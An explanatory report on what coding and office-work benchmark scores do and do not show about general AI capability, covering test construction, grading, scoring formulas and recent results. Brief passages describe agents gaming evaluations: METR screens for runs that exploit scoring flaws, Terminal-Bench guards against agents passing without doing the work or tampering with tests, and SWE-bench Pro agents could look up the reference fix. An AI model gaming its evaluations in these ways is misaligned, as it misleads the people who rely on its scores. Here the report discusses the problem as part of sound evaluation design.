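# How far reported coding and office-work benchmark scores indicate general AI capability

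## What the scores are, and what "general capability" can mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. A company that releases a new model usually publishes its benchmark scores beside those of earlier models and competitors. These have long prominently included scores on programming tests, and more recently scores on tests of office work, such as building a financial model or answering a legal question. Many readers, and often researchers, take rising scores as a sign that AI is becoming more capable in general. Kearns (2025) observed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the field mostly reports benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities.

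A single model's scores can differ widely between benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks model performance, lists it at 79% on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding test, which asks for repairs to real software projects. In February 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reported scores of 30% on APEX-Agents, which tests tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects such as animations and 3D models. Both were the highest scores so far on those tests.

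The model's three scores are on different scales, so no single one can be taken as its capability. The banking, consulting and legal tasks take experts about two hours on average, while the freelance projects took professionals about 29 hours. Automatic checks decide the coding score, an AI model grades the professional tasks against a list of criteria, and human judges compare the freelance work with what a paid professional delivered. Other tests widen the range of scores further. Epoch AI gives the same model 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 21% on chess puzzles.

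The figures also go out of date quickly. By July 2026 the best result on the freelance projects was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Mercor, which runs APEX-Agents, now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% in its *APEX Benchmarks*, but it revised the test in September, so that score can't be compared directly with February's 30%.

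### Models, agents and scores

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its developer trains it to predict the next word in very large collections of writing, and then usually trains it further on particular kinds of task. By itself a model can answer a question, but to open a spreadsheet or run a program it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns. The model issues a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. A model working in this loop is called an agent, and it continues until it submits its work or reaches a limit on time or money.

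Most coding and office-work scores are for agents, which combine a model with a scaffold. For the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticized the work before submission. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that separating the model from its surroundings is becoming impractical and that evaluators should test the whole system. They concede that the same model will then seem more intelligent in a better scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

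A benchmark score condenses many graded attempts into one number, usually a percentage, but what the percentage measures varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, it is the share of problems for which the submitted code passes the automatic checks. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, it is the win-or-tie rate, the share of tasks on which expert graders judge the model's work at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses a similar measure, called the automation rate. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranks models on APEX-Agents by the average share of grading criteria that their work meets. An agent could therefore score 80% by meeting 80% of the criteria on every task, without completing a single task to the full standard.

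### Four steps from a number to a general claim

Someone who moves from a benchmark score to a conclusion about AI in general makes four inferences, usually without noticing:

1. The score reflects correct work on the test.
2. Correct work on the test reflects skill at that kind of task.
3. The skill shows in real coding or office work.
4. Competence at that work indicates ability in general.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. For example, APEX-Agents' grading rewarded noncommittal answers until the benchmark's September revision, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). Even if the tasks were realistic, some credit therefore went to answers that a practicing lawyer or banker would probably not have sent to a client.

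Correct answers can also overstate a skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model may answer every question correctly and still struggle with the same kind of problem when the numbers are large.

Brand and Burnham point out that APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ from real jobs because each task comes with a single fixed set of instructions, whereas people at work go back and forth with clients and colleagues to find out what they want. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But they think even very high scores would mean that workers delegate and check more, not that AI does whole jobs.

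The fourth inference fails most clearly in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, showed real skill in actual competition, under rules that leave no doubt about the result. But it could do nothing else, so *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classes it as exceptional but narrow.

A score can also understate a model's capability if the scaffold is poor. Brand and Burnham suspected that this had happened with the early freelance-project results, partly because Photoshop and some other standard design programs do not run on the Linux desktop the agents had to use.

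### Three meanings of general capability

The fourth inference is also hard to judge because people use "general capability" in at least three senses, and strong evidence for one may be barely relevant to another.

The most familiar meaning of "general capability" is breadth of competence compared with people. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They separate performance, how well a system does a task, from generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "competent" general system must match at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one the 90th, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. In 2023 they judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding, but placed them one level lower overall because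 they did worse at most other tasks. The scheme has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as their standard. They divide intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% on this scale and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%, though stronger models have since replaced both. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that this standard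 requires a system to match the adult in every ability, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialized, economically valuable know-how, so coding and office work are not among their ten abilities. They also do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. OpenAI's charter does nearly the opposite, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Office-work benchmarks are therefore fairly direct evidence under OpenAI's definition but only indirect evidence under the Hendrycks definition.

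Evidence of breadth therefore has to come from many different kinds of task, each with a human comparison. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten mental faculties and reporting where each system falls in the human range on each faculty. The human range would come from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks under the same conditions. They find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Coding and office-work scores do little to fill those gaps. Results also depend on the comparison group. Most adults cannot program, so a model that writes mediocre code would outperform nearly everyone in a general sample but few programmers.

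Psychologists have long used "general intelligence" in a different sense, to describe correlations between abilities rather than how many abilities someone has, as Krakauer (2026) stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor is the single statistical dimension that captures much of this common variation. The evidence for such a factor in AI is a pattern across many models and many tests. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Krakauer reviews, found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in language models' test scores. Where a strong factor exists, a coding score helps predict performance on quite different tests. A group of uniformly weak models could produce the same pattern, however, so the pattern does not show that models are good at everything. It also does not identify a cause. Kearns found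 that the dominant factor in one large collection of results looked like a stand-in for the size of the models.

A third meaning of general capability is efficiency in learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and receive similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone doesn't show this efficiency, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost any task. Evidence of it has to come from unfamiliar tasks, with some control over prior knowledge and practice. Developers' score tables rarely include information about these conditions, so high scores in them don't show whether a system learns efficiently.

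*On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a reply to Chollet's definition in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. The meanings also overlap, because Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. Even on their account, a system with a very long list of fixed skills would fall short.

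### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For a benchmark, this is the degree to which the score supports the claims people base on it.

Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, examined how well benchmark designers attend to this. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to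 measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed.

Almost all the articles had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles gave estimates of uncertainty or ran statistical tests when comparing models, so most offered no way to tell whether a model's lead was due to chance. Just over half (53%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate because one reviewer coded most of the articles, and agreement on the 46 that two people coded was moderate.

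The review ends in eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

- Define the ability precisely, including what falls outside it.
- Keep other demands, such as a fussy answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability.
- Acknowledge the limits of any reused material.
- Prepare for contamination, meaning a model's exposure to the tasks or answers before or during the test.
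- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyze the errors that models make.
- Argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They find it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably inflated scores over time. They are more doubtful when people treat the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning." People could make a similar leap from scores on repairing existing software to claims about software engineering or reasoning.

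There is some evidence that benchmark labels are unreliable guides to the abilities being tested. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two reasoning tests often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, which is not what we would expect if reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The study did not control for overall model strength, which might by itself make reasoning and knowledge hard to distinguish, so it does not prove that the two are one ability. Its results are still a reason to check what a test's tasks require before accepting its label.

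Neither study settles the question for the tests in the opening example. Desai and colleagues left out tasks that take more than one turn, which excludes tests of agents at work. Bean and colleagues covered only conference papers up to 2024, so they may have missed benchmarks that companies released themselves. APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all appeared after 2024. A reader has to examine such tests one at a time, starting with where the tasks came from and who or what decides whether an answer is right.

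## How a coding test is built and scored

A coding benchmark gives a model some existing code and a written request, then checks the code the model produces. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known example, *SWE-bench*, from the records of real software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project's code is stored in a repository. Users open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature, and a programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the change.

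### One task from source to score

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes both the issue and the fix. The issue was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checks usernames against a pattern that ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either the end of the text or the point just before a final line break. A programmer fixed this by changing two lines in one file, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end.

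The task starts from the repository as it was just before this fix. The model receives that code and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the tests. It must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The programmer's fix serves as the reference solution.

The grading uses tests from the project itself. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass once the fix is in place. For the Django task, one such test could submit a username with a final line break and check that Django refuses it. Other tests, called regression tests, pass both before and after the fix and catch patches that break something else. One could check that Django still accepts an ordinary username.

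Once the model submits its patch, the grading software applies it to the old code and runs both groups of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature gets zero. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks the model resolves.

Jimenez and colleagues produced 2,294 such tasks almost automatically. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix. They kept only the tasks that installed and ran, and in which the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

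A typical task requires a small change to a very large codebase. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has about 438,000 lines, and the reference solution edits 33 of them. Much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change. A median of 51 additional tests check that existing functions still work, but 60% of the tasks have only one test that must go from failing to passing, so whether the bug counts as fixed often depends on a single test.

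This design costs little to run, needs no human graders and in principle accepts any solution that behaves correctly. But the programmers wrote their tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix, and OpenAI's later audit found many tests that reject correct solutions. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or easy to maintain.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each patch from files that a search program had picked, rather than working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved 4.8%. Current scores come from agents that can search the repository, run code and correct their own mistakes, so the rise since 2023 reflects better scaffolds as well as better models.

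### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Faults in the original SWE-bench caused some of the models' failures. Some tests were too specific, some issues were too vague to show which of several behaviors the tests required, and some tests failed because of the computer's set-up. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced software engineers (93 of them, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*) review 1,699 of the problems for these faults. Three people examined each problem independently. OpenAI then filtered out the faulty problems and released a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

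The filtering made the score more trustworthy, but it also removed vague bug reports, which are a normal part of a programmer's work. The test therefore no longer covers the skill of working out what a user meant. The tasks still come from the same 12 Python projects. The number of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers.

By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting its own results that month, citing the faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

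Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and covers Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. It also has three parts:

- a public part of 731 tasks from 11 repositories, which anyone can download
- a held-out part of 858 tasks from 12 other repositories, which Scale AI keeps back
- a commercial part of 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-up companies

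The private code is the best protection against a model having seen the answers, but outsiders can't inspect those tasks for mistakes. OpenAI reports results for the public part only, so a "SWE-bench Pro" score in a developer's table may cover well under half of the benchmark. On the public part, an agent could look up the human fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that hides the repository's later history and blocks GitHub to prevent this.

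Unlike SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro addresses vague issues with rewritten task descriptions. These add explicit requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of new functions. This makes a model less likely to fail because it chose a different name, but it also gives the model far more guidance than most bug reports contain.

### One attempt or several

A model often produces different code each time it tries a task, so a score also depends on how many attempts count. Researchers write this as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. OpenAI researchers set out the standard way to estimate it in 2021, together with HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The model makes n attempts at a task, of which c turn out to be correct. Then

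pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all tasks.

If a model makes 20 attempts at a task and gets 2 right, its pass@1 is 1 − 18/20, or 10%. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 attempts, and 43,758 of them contain no correct attempt, so the same model's pass@10 is 1 − 43,758/184,756, or about 76%.

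Pass@1 estimates how often someone who asks once will get working code. Pass@10 is closer to a measure of whether the model can solve the problem at all. A high pass@10 is useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the ten attempts is right. On a benchmark the hidden tests do this, but in a real project a programmer would have to write good tests first or read ten patches.

The two measures can also rank models differently. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per task, the first stays at 50% and the second rises to 99.9%. Real models fall somewhere in between. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time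 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

If an evaluator runs every task five times and reports the average, the score is still an estimate of pass@1, not pass@5. The extra runs make that estimate steadier.

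### Command-line tasks

Every SWE-bench task is a repair or addition to an existing Python project. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Its agents type commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, and grading software checks the state they leave the computer in. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes the 2.0 release, which had 89 tasks, each with its own computing environment, human-written solution and set of tests.

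Version 3.0 replaced these with 74 harder tasks in seven domains. Agents' submissions include databases, mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores. The Terminal-Bench team has experts check whether each task is realistic and whether its instructions match its tests. It also runs an agent to find ways of passing without doing the work. Grading takes place in a separate environment, so an agent has less opportunity to tamper with the tests. Agents may use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the specific task.

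The tests check the finished result, so an agent can reach it by any method, but the instructions have to specify that result exactly. One task in version 4.0 requires a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The instructions list the features to leave out, describe the hidden tests and set a target of at least 5,000 times the original speed. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, objects in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that an agent given this much detail has nothing left to infer. Cognition runs a competing benchmark, but this example supports its objection.

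The small number of tasks also limits what a score can show. With 74 tasks, each is worth about 1.4 percentage points. The two leaders on version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 33.8%, were less than half a task apart. They also ran in different scaffolds, each made by the model's own developer. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by both model and agent because the agent can affect the score.

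The version number matters even more. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents a uniform limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy to distinguish between models, and two had public solutions. The team now treats any such change as a new version that requires fresh runs. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the version. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, had the highest score in the table on version 2.1, with 92.8% against 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On version 4.0, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

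### Code that a maintainer would merge

Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome in a project, for instance because it duplicates an existing function or changes unrelated files. FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept the work. Cognition built the first version with maintainers of 36 open-source repositories, who spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Part of the motivation was METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches from models with high benchmark scores. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, and agents have to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

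Maintainers write a list of criteria for each task and mark some as blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including those for style and readability. For example, a patch that meets criteria worth 70% of the total weight scores 0.7.

The checks for this list include ordinary tests of behavior and a size check that catches patches that change more than they need to. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the original problem. If a correct solution uses different function names from the reference solution, an AI model adapts the tests to fit. A judge model, an AI model that grades in place of people, assesses qualities such as readability.

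One task in a C++ project asked for a single helper function that all warnings would pass through. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the helper, but it sent only the first line of multi-line warnings through it and printed the rest directly. Users would have seen the same output either way. But if a programmer later redirected the helper's output, the first line of each multi-line warning would be separated from the rest. This was a blocker under the maintainer's criteria, so the patch scored zero. It would probably have passed under SWE-bench's method, because its tests check only behavior.

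Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more repositories and include 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 67% more files. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

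Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the score and probably higher, because a patch that clears the blockers earns at most one point and often less.

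This design comes closest to how programmers judge one another's work, but it relies on more judgment than SWE-bench does. Another maintainer might have accepted the split warnings. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from leaking into training data but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Cognition has a stake in the results because it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. There is no obvious sign that this helped SWE-2, which fell from third among the eight models in Cognition's comparison on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

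### METR's time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR instead reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people took one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For some tasks METR lacks reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead.

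METR next tests the model as an agent, choosing a scaffold and adjusting it on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred other tasks. Software and staff look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the result.

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task, and it fits a logistic curve to them. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It can be written as

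p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half.

If a model's h is two hours and its b is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If b were 2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be one hour, while the 50% horizon would still be two hours. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs dependable results, though it still means one failure in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

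The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project. A programmer who already knew the code would often be quicker, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer.

Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no fixed ceiling, and METR has used it to compare models going back to 2019. Estimating it still requires tasks that the model fails, because otherwise the data don't show where the curve drops to 50%. When METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks in January, the set already had few that the newest models could not do. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, gives about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2,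 about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the Mythos result in May 2026.

### The latest scores and what they leave out

The top scores on these tests come from different dates, and the top models on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode are newer than those in the other two rows.

| Test | What the score counts | Top result at that date | Model | Source |
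|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Share of tasks that pass every hidden test | 80.9%, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Share of tasks solved | 57.9%, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cognition |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Average weighted score, with zero for any blocker | 49.1%, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| METR time horizon | Human task length at 50% success | At least 16 hours, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Metavert |

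All four tests start after someone has decided what to build. In each, the agent gets a single request, works alone and hands in a result. Programmers also spend time finding out what users need, persuading colleagues, reviewing other people's code and dealing with the consequences of their own decisions for years. FrontierCode covers some of this indirectly by penalizing code that would cause problems later, but no agent has to maintain what it wrote.

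Automatic grading further narrows coding tests, largely to the parts of programming where success is easiest to define. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

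METR has also estimated time horizons in fields other than software. It found similar exponential growth but horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks but scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The index's freelance projects were longer than that, but they also required skills, such as animation, that METR's coding tests don't cover.

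## How an office-work test is built and scored

Coding benchmarks can score work by running hidden tests, but most office work can't be scored this way because a program can't easily check whether a legal memo is sound or an animation looks professional. Designers of office-work tests therefore have to decide who will judge the work and what the judge will compare it with. The three tests that Brand and Burnham compared in February 2026 differ on both points and on most others.

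| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations (220 public) | 480 from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia (10 public) |
| Origin | Professionals' recreations of their own work | Professionals' inventions, with later changes to make them harder | Finished jobs from the freelance platform Upwork |
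| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| What the model receives | A request and the necessary files | A request and a cluttered file system | A client's brief and the necessary files |
| Grader | Professionals who don't know which work is the model's | A judge model with a list of criteria | Trained evaluators |
| What the score counts | Wins and ties against a professional | Tasks in which the answer meets every criterion | Projects done at least as well as by the freelancer |

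### One GDPval task from request to verdict

OpenAI drew GDPval's tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total pay in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and each task went through about five human reviews.

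The 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses and film editors, but the test covers only part of their work. A nursing task may involve writing a care plan, but no task involves examining a patient. The test also leaves out work that requires conversations with other people, a company's own software, or extensive know-how that is hard to write down.

In one task summarized by Brand and Burnham, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must send a quote to a prospective client. The model receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to search the web for World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet, then submit an Excel file. The professional who wrote the task also prepared a quote as the reference solution.

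A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the price list and the two unlabeled quotes. The grader might check that the prices match the list, that the quote meets the standards and that a client could follow it. The grader then rates the model's quote as better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

In OpenAI's first experiment, each model attempted every public task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave nine verdicts per model on each task. If graders prefer the model's work four times, prefer the professional's three times and declare two ties, the model's win-or-tie rate on that task is 6/9, or 67%, and its win rate is 4/9, or 44%. The same calculation across the 220 public tasks gives the model's overall score.

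Claude Opus 4.1 came first in that experiment with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) described the best models as already approaching the quality of experts' work. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

The number of ties affects how to read these figures. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties, so the two were three points apart on the win-or-tie rate but ten points apart on wins. Ties also raise the rate that indicates parity above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

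Individual verdicts are quite noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two verdicts as full agreement if they matched, half agreement if only one was a tie, and no agreement if they were opposites. On this measure, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Graders choosing among the three verdicts at random would reach about 56%. A score across 220 tasks averages out much of this noise, but a model's result on a single task or occupation is much less reliable.

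The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because graders could have recognized some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation probably affected the results too. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its work before submitting it, mostly for layout and formatting problems.

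A win-or-tie rate counts every loss equally, although some losses would matter far more than others in a real office. OpenAI had other experts review a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of these losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, the category for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

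The score doesn't directly show how much time a model would save, either. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But a professional needed about 109 minutes to review the model's work, and GPT-5's win rate was only 39%. If someone reviews one attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the model's version falls short, the expected time is about 360 minutes (109 + 0.61 × 404, plus a few minutes for the model). That is only 1.12 times faster than without the model. This estimate is rough, partly because many losing attempts would need corrections rather than a fresh start.

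The human times are also estimates. The professionals reported how long their tasks would take in real life, and reviewers checked the figures. The seven-hour average comes from the paper's main text, while a table of all 1,320 tasks has an average of 8.6 hours and a median of four, so a typical task is about half a day's work.

GDPval's detailed requests make its tasks easier, because the model doesn't have to work out what the client wants. OpenAI tested this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham noticed that newer models also have an advantage on about 5% of the public tasks, which are set at a time that has now passed. One of these asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the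 first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### Elo ratings and GDPval-AA

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained a judge model to predict which version an expert would prefer. The judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on the same measure. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models. The judge was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. OpenAI therefore still recommends human experts for grading.

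Artificial Analysis, an independent AI-testing company, runs a version called GDPval-AA that needs no human graders. It uses the 220 public tasks and gives every model the same scaffold. When Brand and Burnham reviewed it, a judge model (Gemini 3 Pro) compared the work of two AI models at a time and did not use the professional's version. Artificial Analysis then converted the results into Elo ratings.

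Elo ratings come from chess. Each competitor has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how a match between them will go. In the standard form, competitor A's expected score against competitor B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. If A is 100 points ahead, its expected score is 0.64. If A is 400 points ahead, it is 0.91.

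Ratings change when results differ from these predictions. After a match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is A's actual score, E is its expected score, and K sets how fast ratings move. If two models both start at 1,000 and K is 32, the winner of their first comparison rises to 1,016 and the loser drops to 984. Beating a much stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weak one, because the expected score was lower.

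The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change its predictions, so a rating of 1,500 has no meaning without the others. In the medical equipment example, every model might leave out a required standard and produce a quote that no company could send. The judge would still prefer some quotes to others, and one model would get the highest rating. A rise in the top rating shows that the newest model beats older ones, but not that its work is good enough to use.

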